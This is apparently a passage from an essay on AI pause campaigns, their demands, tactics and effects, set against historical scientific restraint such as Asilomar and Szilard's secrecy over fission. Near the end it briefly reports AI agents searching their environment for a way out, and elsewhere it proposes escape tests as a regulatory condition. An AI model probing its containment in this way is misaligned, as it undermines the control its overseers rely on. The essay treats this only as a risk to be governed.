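| Stop AI | AGI | Governments | Never |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Governments | With scientific consensus and public support |
| San Francisco march, July 2026 | More powerful models | Company heads, if all their rivals and China do the same | Not stated |
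| Irreplaceable | Rapid AI development | Congress | When the public and Congress have set rules |
| Aguirre, September 2026 | The most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement | Every country | Not stated |

The conditions in the last column could make these halts last for very different lengths of time. Irreplaceable's freeze could end within weeks if Congress passed a weak law, because it lasts only until rules exist, whether or not they work. The 2025 statement requires scientific consensus, which could take decades given how widely researchers disagree now. Someone who thinks a few years of safety research would be enough could back that statement and find that they had supported something close to a permanent ban.

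### How a campaign is meant to work

The simplest route is to tell people about AI risk. Grace had no trouble discussing it with strangers, including a make-up artist and a driver in Santiago who had a book on the subject open on the front seat. She guessed that the sceptics who can't be persuaded are concentrated in intellectual circles close to the people who worry about AI. She expected that if the public came to see AI as dangerous, this would affect thousands of decisions, such as which jobs people take and which laws pass. Her evidence was a handful of conversations, but it is mostly consistent with surveys of the public.

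*Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) recommends the nuclear freeze movement as a model for campaigners who want a law. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Earlier campaigns had opposed particular weapons, which involved technical arguments that most people avoided. Forsberg's proposal took one sentence to explain and didn't ask either country to stop alone.

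Local activists put a nuclear weapons freeze on the ballot in three districts of western Massachusetts, and 59% of voters approved it, although Ronald Reagan won there. Later ballot measures covered about a third of the American electorate and passed almost everywhere. In June 1982, around a million people marched to Central Park.

The nuclear freeze campaign won wide public support but had much less effect on the law. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate did not, and Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states the next year. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles, though historians still argue about how much the movement contributed. An AI freeze would be harder to arrange, because two governments owned nearly all the nuclear weapons and had no mass market for them, whereas many companies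 are developing AI and selling it to the public.

Public criticism targets particular people. The July marchers wanted each company's head to make a promise that would be embarrassing to break. If the promise is conditional on everyone else making it too, nobody can use the excuse that they can't stop alone, so a refusal would be informative. But such a promise requires nothing of a company until the others agree, and adding China to the condition makes agreement much less likely.

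Disapproval can also stop people from doing something without a promise or a law. Grace gave the example of Victorian clothes, which plenty of people think look better than modern ones. Nobody has banned them, but hardly anyone wears them in the street because it goes against social convention.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in 2023 that moral stigma could slow AI more than a formal moratorium would. He expected people to turn against AI over visible harms such as lost jobs, pornography made from their neighbours' faces, or murders committed with drones. Once the public saw AI research as evil, he argued, researchers would leave for other well-paid work, because they are used to being admired and have little experience of being hated. Investors, banks, lawyers and landlords would keep their distance in case the stigma spread to them. Bans would then be easier to pass, and he noted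 that the public already found chemical weapons and human cloning disgusting when governments banned them. Miller forecast this backlash but did not say in that essay whether it would be good.

One advantage of stigma over persuading individuals to quit is that it also deters the people who would replace them. In the earlier example, a fifth of researchers refused to work on the largest models, but this delayed strong AI by only about two and a half months because replacements offset 90% of the loss. If replacements had offset only half of it, the delay would have been about 13 months.

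However, stigma is a crude tool because it would drive out the people who care most about others' opinions and leave the field to those who don't. It would also affect safety researchers at the same companies, since their friends and landlords are unlikely to distinguish between teams. There is little stigma so far. Investors bought a record amount of Anthropic's shares in November 2026, and the company has no shortage of applicants.

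### Does campaigning make enemies of researchers?

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, thought attempts to slow AI research through regulation would fail, because politicians, voters and businesses all like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also expected such attempts to make AI researchers see safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". That would be a serious loss, because careful practice inside companies depends on researchers who listen to safety advice.

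Grace quoted Byrnes in her 2022 essay and disagreed. She argued that researchers don't want to destroy the world, and many of them think AI might, so asking for caution is a way of cooperating with them. Demanding caution wouldn't violate their rights either, because they have no moral right to endanger everyone else. She accepted that researchers might react badly, but objected to calling the campaign a betrayal, because they are more likely to feel betrayed if safety advocates keep describing it that way. And even if safety researchers should stay on good terms with the companies, some of the many people who aren't safety researchers could campaign instead.

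That last point holds in theory, but campaigners have not kept the roles apart. Trazzi's planned speakers for the July march included the president of MIRI and David Krueger, who both also want machine learning researchers to take their technical arguments seriously. An engineer who resents a protest outside the office may well be less willing to listen to the people who spoke at it.

Events since 2022 support each of them in part. More than 1,300 employees of the leading companies signed the July letter after three years of protests outside those companies' offices. The Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. Sloan thought this came close in spirit to what the marchers wanted. So protest did not make the subject untouchable, as Byrnes had feared it would.

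But he was right to expect resistance once somebody proposed a law. People with money at stake seem to mind legislation much more than protests. In 2024 a California bill would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. It bitterly divided AI researchers, with Hinton and Bengio for it and Andrew Ng against, and the governor vetoed it. The following year a group of investors and OpenAI's president launched a political fund of more than $100 million to oppose strict rules on AI.

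Campaigns also put the most pressure on whoever is easiest to reach, which again raises the worry that they will slow careful developers first. Activists can protest outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, but they can't hold the same march in Beijing. Forsberg had this problem with the Soviet Union and responded by asking for a freeze on both sides. Some AI campaigners now do the same. *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l'IA*, in L'Agenda Militant Indépendant, announces a march on 14 November from the American embassy to the Chinese one, to ask Trump and Xi Jinping for an agreement to end the race. The demand is fair to both sides, but almost all the pressure still falls on the American one.

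### Do outsiders know enough?

People who have never trained a model may ask for the wrong thing. One sign at the October walkout read "Water For People, Not Data Centers", which is a reasonable concern but has little to do with losing control of AI. If a state banned new data centres to protect its water, most of them would be built in another state.

Grace answered that people can slow a technology down without understanding it. They would have to understand it to speed it up, but badly aimed rules slow things down all the time, usually by accident. Opponents of genetic engineering have held it back considerably without knowing how it works.

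This argument is probably right about speed, but campaigners also want safety. A badly designed halt could stop a company from retraining a model to behave better, or stop outside researchers from studying one, while a rival abroad carried on. The public's lack of technical knowledge does less harm if the public decides whether to accept a risk and technical people then write the rules. Countries regulate medicines in roughly this way, even though few patients could understand a drug trial.

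### Can anybody know when it is safe to continue?

The pause letter's signers wanted powerful AI systems developed only when people were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. In *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, Bailey (2023) objected that this required nearly perfect foresight, and that people are terrible at foresight, especially about the end of the world. In 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds at three to one against humanity surviving the century. Five years later the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that famine would kill hundreds of millions of people in the 1970s. Bailey preferred the usual method of trial and error.

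The failed predictions of extinction are weaker evidence than they seem. Even if Russell was right about the odds, people had a one in four chance of surviving. Suppose someone initially thought a 75% risk and a 5% risk were equally plausible. Survival was 3.8 times as likely under the lower figure, so they should now favour it by about four to one, which still leaves a roughly 20% chance that Russell was right. The failure of Ehrlich's famine prediction is better evidence for Bailey, because people would have been there to see the outcome either way.

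Trial and error assumes that people will survive the errors. It worked for aviation because a crash killed hundreds of people, not everyone. Continuing to build stronger models also takes foresight, because a company that trains one is predicting that it can control the result. Bailey relied partly on GPT-4's limits, such as needing a person's prompt before it would reason, but agents have since made that example outdated.

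He does have a good point that a halt will never end if it waits for proof that a technology will have positive effects, because nobody can prove that. Specific conditions are easier to meet. A government could, for example, require a company to show that a model cannot escape its test environment even with help from a team of experts and other models. Companies would at least know what they had to do, and outsiders could see whether they had done it.

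### Does talk of extinction hide present harms?

The 2023 editorial in Nature gave two reasons for ending talk of doomsday. First, governments that believe AI is all-powerful will compete harder to have it. Second, letters from industry leaders let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute said such letters draw "boundaries around who counts as an expert in this conversation". Ryan Calo, a law professor, wrote in Undark that money and attention are finite, and that AI was already making biased decisions, displacing workers and using a great deal of energy. He suspected that companies would much rather discuss a hypothetical catastrophe than these problems, because dealing with it would require only some vague white papers and workshops led by philosophers.

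A commenter on Calo's article replied that not building the technology would also prevent the present harms. That is true of a halt, though not of every measure against extinction, and a halt on new models would not affect a biased system that a hospital already uses.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three experiments on whether one worry displaces the other, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed some participants headlines about AI wiping out humanity. Those participants became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation, which they still thought more pressing. The experiments didn't test what happens when a legislator has time for only one bill or a foundation has a fixed budget, which was Calo's concern.

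The campaigners have changed since he wrote. The 2023 letter came from scientists and technology executives, whereas climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unionists founded Irreplaceable. Aguirre now demands criminal liability for executives, which would be a much greater burden on companies than a workshop.

### Lawbreaking and violence

PauseAI rejects any protest that breaks the law. Elmore told Goldman that she had thrown out the two men who went on to start Stop AI, because they wanted civil disobedience. Social scientists have studied whether a radical group helps or hurts a moderate one with the same aim. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that reading about disruptive tactics made a moderate group in the same movement look more reasonable by comparison and increased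 support for it. Radical aims did not have this effect.

Markus Ostarek and colleagues tested the idea on a real protest in Britain, surveying about 1,400 people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's main ring road for several days in 2022. Support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, mainly among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil, while support for climate policy did not change. The effect is small, and Friends of the Earth had been famous for fifty years, whereas PauseAI is young and has a name that is easy to confuse with Stop AI's. PauseAI may therefore get some of the blame for Stop AI's actions instead of the benefit.

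Violence may lose a campaign public support. The political scientist Omar Wasow estimated that violent protests in the 1960s pushed white American voters towards the Republicans, while nonviolent ones helped the Democrats. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to shelter in place after callers told police that a co-founder of Stop AI was threatening to murder people there. Stop AI says it had removed him from the group. In April 2026 somebody tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home. The 20-year-old suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. He had also asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting there after being told it would. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

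Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the movement, told Goldman that when prominent people keep insisting that everyone will soon die, nobody should be surprised if an anxious young follower does something extreme. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it wrong to blame such acts on the existence of groups that want a pause. Both can be right. The belief that extinction is near gives some people a motive for violence, but if the danger is real, staying silent about it is a poor way to prevent that violence. Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI argued that nonviolent protest gives frightened people something else to do. That seems plausible, though nobody can count the attacks it may have prevented.

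### What campaigns have changed so far

Much of the public agreed with campaigners early on. Stop AI cites a September 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 63% of Americans said regulators should actively try to prevent superintelligence. In a poll the Future of Life Institute published alongside the 2025 statement, 64% said superhuman AI should not be built until it was proved safe, or should never be built. By contrast, 70% of the researchers who answered AAAI's survey that year opposed halting research into AGI until people could fully control it. The questions were worded differently, and both polls came from organisations that want tighter rules, but the gap between the public and the field is probably real.

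It is much less clear that campaigns produced these opinions. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. The pause letter appeared between those dates, but ChatGPT was also reaching most of its first users then. By 2025, after two years of growing protest, the share had barely changed, at 50%. People can also favour a ban but hardly think about it when they vote.

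Within eight months of the 2023 letter, the US Senate had held hearings on AI, Britain had hosted an international summit on AI safety, and President Biden had ordered companies to report their largest training runs. The letter's signers had wanted governments to track powerful AI systems, so this was a partial success, although officials had many other reasons to act that year. The success was also fragile, as President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

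Companies did not do what the letter asked. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told The Guardian six months later that he had never expected them to, and that executives could not stop because they were in a "race to the bottom". Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, but he did not present this as a pause, and outsiders could not check his claim. The following month, Google announced that it was training a new model, Gemini.

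In her essay, Grace guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories that the danger was a massive problem would get a decent slowdown, though she admitted she had little evidence. In 2026 the companies' heads came much closer to the campaigners' view, and by September several of those leaders had said they were convinced. OpenAI paused briefly after its own incidents, and Anthropic went on developing its models faster than ever. Persuading the leaders has been much easier than getting them to stop, which strengthens the campaigners' case for going to governments.

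Within days of Amodei's essay, Trazzi called on San Francisco's mayor and board of supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause inside the city, because the federal government had not responded. The city couldn't enforce the pause on a company that moved its work to another county, but campaigners can meet city officials more easily than the president.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

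Governments were talking about pacing by September. During the week of the UN General Assembly that month, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" in his farewell address. Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation and common standards for testing models. According to Aguirre, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

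The agreements that followed required little of their signatories, as Calo had predicted. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) described a declaration of 9 November signed by six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

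What Trump says about the danger of AI has changed more than his policy. The Associated Press reported on 14 September that he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Three weeks later he announced a task force on superintelligence under the director of national intelligence, and in early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. But on 19 November, according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026), he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management and that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". Because most of the frontier companies are American, campaigners who want a treaty need either to change his mind or to wait for another president.

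On 23 November, Al Jazeera reported, Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. His term ends in December 2026, so someone else will have to hold them to it. The deadline is about eight months after March 2027, by which time Amodei thought a catastrophic attack might be possible.

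## What do other sciences show about who gets a field to hold back?

Biologists and nuclear physicists have several times stopped or hidden their own work because they thought it dangerous. In most of the well-known cases, people inside the field raised the alarm. When researchers voluntarily gave up work they could already do, they stopped for about a year at most. Restraint lasted longer only where a funder, journal editors or a government took charge of it. The two cases people cite most often to AI researchers are the pause in gene splicing that began in 1974 and Leo Szilard's campaign in 1939 to keep discoveries about nuclear fission out of print.

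### The pause on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA joined together from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He planned to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in his laboratory, described the plan at a workshop, and Robert Pollack, a 31-year-old microbiologist, telephoned Berg to object. According to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed the *E. coli* step that autumn. Fredrickson later directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, when it wrote the rules for this work, so he knew the events well but had an interest in how they looked.

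The work soon became much easier. At a conference in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described an enzyme that let researchers join DNA from almost any two sources. The next morning, after about half an hour, the remaining attendees voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger. The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small group in April 1974.

In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and eight colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria or to DNA from other viruses. The signers admitted that they were going on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that their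 colleagues would lose some worthwhile experiments. The signers included Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had done much of the leading work on recombinant DNA.

In *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for MIRI, Grace (2015) found that all scientists observed the moratorium, although some disagreed with it and nobody could enforce it. Because nobody inspected laboratories, this means only that no violation became known. The signers had kept the list of experiments it covered short, partly so that others would accept it.

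### Asilomar and the rules that followed

The pause gave Berg time to organise a conference in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. About 150 molecular biologists from 13 countries came, along with several lawyers and 16 journalists. The meeting was bad-tempered. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without detailed restrictions. When one panel proposed strict rules, a British bacteriologist made its members admit how little experience they had with bacteria that cause epidemics. On the last evening a law professor explained what scientists and their universities might owe if somebody fell ill. The explanation frightened people, and Grace thinks it pushed them towards agreement. The organisers stayed up that night writing a statement, and the next day only four or five people voted against it.

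*Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) matched precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment.

| Estimated risk | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking; prompt disinfection |
| Low | No sucking liquid into pipettes by mouth; safety cabinets for work that produces a spray |
| Moderate | Gloves; air pressure low enough that air flows inwards; bacteria or viruses that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
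| High | Air locks; showers on leaving; treatment of air and waste; organisms that have passed rigorous tests |
| Too high for now | No work with DNA from the most dangerous germs or with toxin genes, and no large cultures that could make harmful products |

The NIH made the statement its interim rule the day after the conference and issued fuller guidelines in 1976. These combined four levels of laboratory containment with three levels of weakened bacteria, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. At the middle level of weakening, only about one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the lab. The NIH funded the vast majority of the research and could withhold money from anyone who ignored the rules.

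Compliance was good but not perfect. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone an insulin gene used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified, and the public heard about it only months later. The NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978. The voluntary pause had lasted seven months, but strict rules backed by funding lasted nearly four years, during which many researchers had to wait for scarce high-security laboratories.

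### What outsiders added in Cambridge

A group of politically active scientists, Science for the People, sent the Asilomar conference an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate themselves wisely and that the moratorium should continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter. The public did get a say the following year in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a special laboratory for the work.

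The city council held two packed hearings in the summer of 1976. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that it then voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed either of the two most secure kinds of laboratory. The council also wanted a review board. Some people suggested filling it with supporters and opponents of the research, but the city manager rejected this in an August letter (City of Cambridge, 1976) because it would set the two sides against each other. Most of the members he chose were not scientists.

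The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony, deliberated for another 25, and unanimously decided the work could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. The council made nearly all of the board's recommendations law in February 1977. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, the best-known opponent, voted for them, but Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that he also filed an affidavit recording his opposition.

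Cambridge passed an ordinance, although the National Library of Medicine's account says that no federal, state or local proposal for legal controls became law. The ordinance changed the safety rules only a little, but it made them binding on everyone in the city, including companies that took no federal money. When the biotechnology company Biogen announced plans to open a plant there in 1980, the city revived the board to consider rules for manufacturing, as The Harvard Crimson (1980) reported. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so the law evidently did not drive the industry away. The board is also a fair answer to the worry that laypeople would ban what they did not understand.

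Outsiders had influenced the scientists even before the hearings. Many people at Asilomar wanted to regulate themselves so that Congress would not do it for them.

### Doubts about Asilomar as a model

The danger turned out to be close to non-existent, so nobody knows whether the rules would have contained a real one. Grace illustrates the problem with organisms that escape about once a month. Precautions that halve the chance of an escape would halve the harm from an organism that causes a stomach ache, but if a single escape would wreck civilisation, they would delay the disaster by only about a month.

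Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a social history of the controversy, complained that the conference considered only experiments that its participants wanted to do. The organisers left out military uses and the genetic engineering of people, and paid little attention to commerce. Berg and David Baltimore, another organiser, replied that the meeting succeeded *because* it kept to scientific questions. They are probably right about why the scientists agreed, but this makes Asilomar a poor guide to disputes that are mostly political. The historian Benjamin Hurlbut similarly objects that the usual story of Asilomar encourages scientists to think they should decide which risks the public may discuss.

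There is also good evidence that insiders judge their own work too kindly. Berg, Watson and Maxine Singer, who helped organise the conference, all noticed that people thought their own experiments were safe but accepted that other people's might not be. Even Pollack said he would probably have explained away his worry if his own research had been at stake.

A voluntary agreement among scientists also does little to bind governments. At the end of the conference, a Soviet delegate said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. At the time, his government was setting up Biopreparat, a secret programme that later used genetic engineering to develop weapons. Western governments learned how large it was only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989.

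### Szilard's first attempt

In 1933 Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron strikes an atom and releases more neutrons, which then strike other atoms and do the same. He patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. The next year he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another.

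In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Weart explains that leading British physicists were unenthusiastic because they thought Szilard's reaction wouldn't work, abhorred scientific secrecy, and suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent. They were right about the physics. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, says that nobody then knew of any process that could sustain such a reaction. He calls Szilard half crank and half visionary.

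In January 1939 Szilard heard that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep related results secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi considered a chain reaction a remote possibility, by which he meant a 10% chance. Szilard recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Fermi thought being conservative meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

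Fermi eventually went along with the majority, and by early April the plan had nearly worked. The Columbia physicists had asked the main American physics journal to hold back their papers. A group in Washington had promised to cooperate, British physicists supported the plan, and Niels Bohr had drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait. Frédéric Joliot's laboratory in Paris was the only important one that had not joined.

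Szilard had handled Joliot badly. In February he wrote that he would send a telegram if the Americans decided on secrecy, but he sent nothing for weeks. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days after Szilard and didn't mention secrecy. Joliot's team assumed that the idea had lapsed, and in March it published its finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons. When a proper request came, the French refused. They believed in open science, thought a bomb was many years away, needed credit for their discoveries to raise money, and doubted that everyone would keep a pact that only two refugees seemed to be promoting. A mistaken news report had also convinced them that the secret was already out.

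At Columbia the decision was up to George Pegram, the head of physics, who chose to publish. Szilard later learned that the choice rested partly on a misunderstanding. Rabi had discovered that a physicist in Illinois knew the results, and concluded that they had leaked. But Szilard had told that physicist, who had promised to keep them secret.

On 22 April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each split atom releases. It was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Three German scientists soon wrote to their government about uranium, and Britain began its own research.

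### Why secrecy worked in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans carried on. Szilard withheld a paper and persuaded others to do the same. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to conceal a measurement showing that carbon absorbs so few neutrons that it could be used to build a reactor. This time Pegram took Szilard's side, and Fermi complied. German physicists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly, gave up on carbon, and relied on a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of.

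In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium, without realising its relevance to bombs. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had just begun asking journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them, and within a few weeks the committee had complete control over what Americans published on the subject. The government took no part. Breit expected to publish the papers later with their original dates, so authors would still get credit for being first. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that the country was now practically at war.

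MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises another of Grace's case studies, concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project but may have made little difference, because the project fell far behind for other reasons. Weart gives secrecy more credit and thinks publishing the carbon measurement could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Szilard wanted physicists to keep their work secret, not to stop it. He helped get Albert Einstein's warning about uranium to President Roosevelt, then worked with Fermi on the first reactor. A company that hides its training methods from rivals is closer to his example than one that pauses. The secrecy also lasted much longer than its founders expected. Wellerstein traces how the physicists' private arrangement had become military secrecy by 1943, and the army kept much of it after the war.

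### Four later attempts

In 2011, laboratories in Rotterdam and Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Advisers to the US government asked journals to leave the details out of the two papers describing the work, and many other scientists objected to the experiments. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including the leaders of both teams, announced a 60-day pause, which they extended to about a year. Journals published both papers in 2012 anyway, and the experiments resumed in 2013.

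The next pause followed accidents in 2014, when American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and staff at another found forgotten vials of smallpox. A group of scientists called for limits on experiments that make dangerous viruses more transmissible, and that October the government stopped paying for such work on flu, SARS and MERS. The pause interrupted 21 projects, although officials later exempted ten. It never applied to private money or to other countries, and a review procedure replaced it in December 2017.

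Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants would inherit. In March 2015 a group that included Berg and Baltimore strongly discouraged anyone from trying it in patients. *Trust in Science* points out that events closely followed those of the 1970s, with private discussions, a published appeal and then a conference. This time a researcher in Shenzhen, He Jiankui, ignored the appeal, and in November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. Several scientists abroad had known of his plans and not alerted the public. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. In 2019 Berg and 17 others called for a worldwide moratorium, but many countries already had laws against the practice, some from the 1990s. In her later essay on slowing AI, Grace cites human genetic modification as a technology that countries barely pursue, even though it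 could make them more competitive and they have not explicitly agreed to hold back.

The most recent warning concerns mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things have a "handedness", and a mirror bacterium would be made of their mirror images. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that such bacteria might evade immune systems and natural predators and spread uncontrollably. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells themselves, and they thought success was at least a decade away. Since then, scientists have held meetings in Paris and Manchester, and a UNESCO committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Researchers still disagree about which work to restrict, since mirror-image molecules could make useful drugs and can't reproduce. Mirror life is an easier test than AI, because giving up something nobody can make yet is much less of a sacrifice than stopping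 a thriving business.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who raised the alarm | How near the danger seemed | What stopped, and for how long | Main cost | Who enforced it | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1939 | Szilard | Years away, if real | Some publication, for weeks | Credit for discoveries | Nobody | No |
| Fission papers, 1940 | Szilard, then Breit | Urgent because of the war | American publication, until the state took over | Delayed credit | Journal editors, then the state | Yes |
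| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Leading molecular biologists | Experiments already planned | Two types of experiment, for seven months | Delayed research | Nobody at first, then the NIH | As far as anyone knows |
| Cambridge, 1976 | Local politicians and dissenting scientists | Laboratory already planned | Riskier experiments, for seven months | Delayed research | The city | Yes |
| Bird flu, 2012 | Government advisers and other scientists | Virus already existed | Some experiments, for a year | Delayed research | Nobody | Yes |
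| US virus funding, 2014 | Scientists, after accidents | Experiments under way | Federal money, for three years | 21 interrupted projects | US government | Partly |
| Heritable gene editing | Leading biologists | Technique already available | Pregnancies from edited embryos, with no end date | Possible prevention of disease | National laws | One known violator |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Biologists, some from the field | At least a decade away | Work towards mirror cells, with no end date | Little so far | Researchers and funders | Too early to tell |

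Insiders usually started these efforts, but lasting restraint usually followed outside pressure. Physicists accepted censorship once there was a war, and biologists accepted rules partly because they feared Congress. Most of the laws on heritable editing came before the scientists' appeals, so insiders don't always have to go first. Nobody in the table stopped existing work for long just by persuading the people who did it.

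### The calls that nobody remembers

These cases are famous partly because most of them worked. Suppose that researchers make 100 calls for restraint and 10 succeed. If historians remember every success but only a tenth of the failures, they will know of 10 successes and 9 failures and conclude that such calls work about half the time. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* searched for cases similar to AI in which private actors had restrained themselves, and found only six, including Asilomar and the physicists of 1939.

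Szilard had several failures that people seldom cite. British physicists turned down his plan in 1935. In July 1945, about 70 scientists on the atomic bomb project signed his petition against using the bomb on Japan without first giving the country a chance to surrender, but the petition never reached President Truman. Grace also mentions an attempt to copy Asilomar for stem-cell research, which failed because the dispute was about ethics rather than laboratory safety.

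People also forget restraint that regulators impose quietly. Grace's essay on slowing AI gives the example of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s. Governments can therefore hold back a valuable technology for decades, and this ban may have led to a great many deaths.

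### How well does AI fit?

In 2015, Grace compared Asilomar with AI, and two of the differences she found have since shrunk. One was that eminent biologists had led the action on recombinant DNA, while AI researchers rarely led action on AI risk. By 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had called for a way to slow down. The other was that Asilomar dealt with immediate risks, while most work on AI safety looked at least 15 years ahead. By 2026, Amodei thought a catastrophic attack could be months away.

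The commercial difference has grown. Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, in 1976, two years after he signed the letter. Berg thinks the prospect of commercial products later made people lose interest in banning the research, and he advises publicly funded scientists to find common cause with the public before companies get involved. That opportunity has passed for AI. Biotechnology companies voluntarily followed the NIH's guidelines, often more carefully than universities did, so businesses can accept safety rules. But those rules let them keep selling products, which a long halt might not.

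Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, far fewer than the laboratories that could splice genes in 1975, so the number of actors should be less of an obstacle to holding back. But even a few actors can fail to hold back. In early 1939 only two groups in the world were doing the crucial experiment on neutrons, and one of them was enough to defeat the plan to keep the results unpublished.

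AI researchers also haven't agreed on a hazard, but biologists disagreed about the size of theirs and still managed to pause. They could do so because the 1974 letter described the forbidden experiments so precisely that a biologist could tell whether next week's work was on the list. The 2023 AI pause letter called for a pause on training models "more powerful than GPT-4", which is much vaguer because a developer can't always tell how powerful a model will be before training it. A limit on computing power, like those proposed for international agreements, would be easier to apply.

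The comparison is probably weakest on detection. A biologist who secretly broke the moratorium would have gained very little, because academic careers depend on publishing, and publishing the work would have revealed the violation. He Jiankui's secret also came out largely because he wanted recognition for the births. An AI company, however, can make money from a model without revealing anything about its training. An AI moratorium modeled on the 1974 one would therefore need inspections, which the biologists managed without.

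AI may also be harder to contain than bacteria. In 2026, OpenAI's agents more or less studied their environment for a way out, which bacteria don't do. Companies also intend to release most of their models to the public. The organiser's note for *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* makes the same point about biology, where people in 1975 equated safety with keeping organisms inside a laboratory. That approach was never much help with crops meant for open fields.

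AI also has no equivalent of the NIH, a single funder that nearly every researcher depended on. Companies pay for most frontier training with their own or investors' money. The closest substitutes are probably the few firms that make advanced chips and run large data centres, because developers can't easily do without them. But those firms earn more when AI companies train more, so they are unlikely to restrict sales for safety reasons unless a government makes them.
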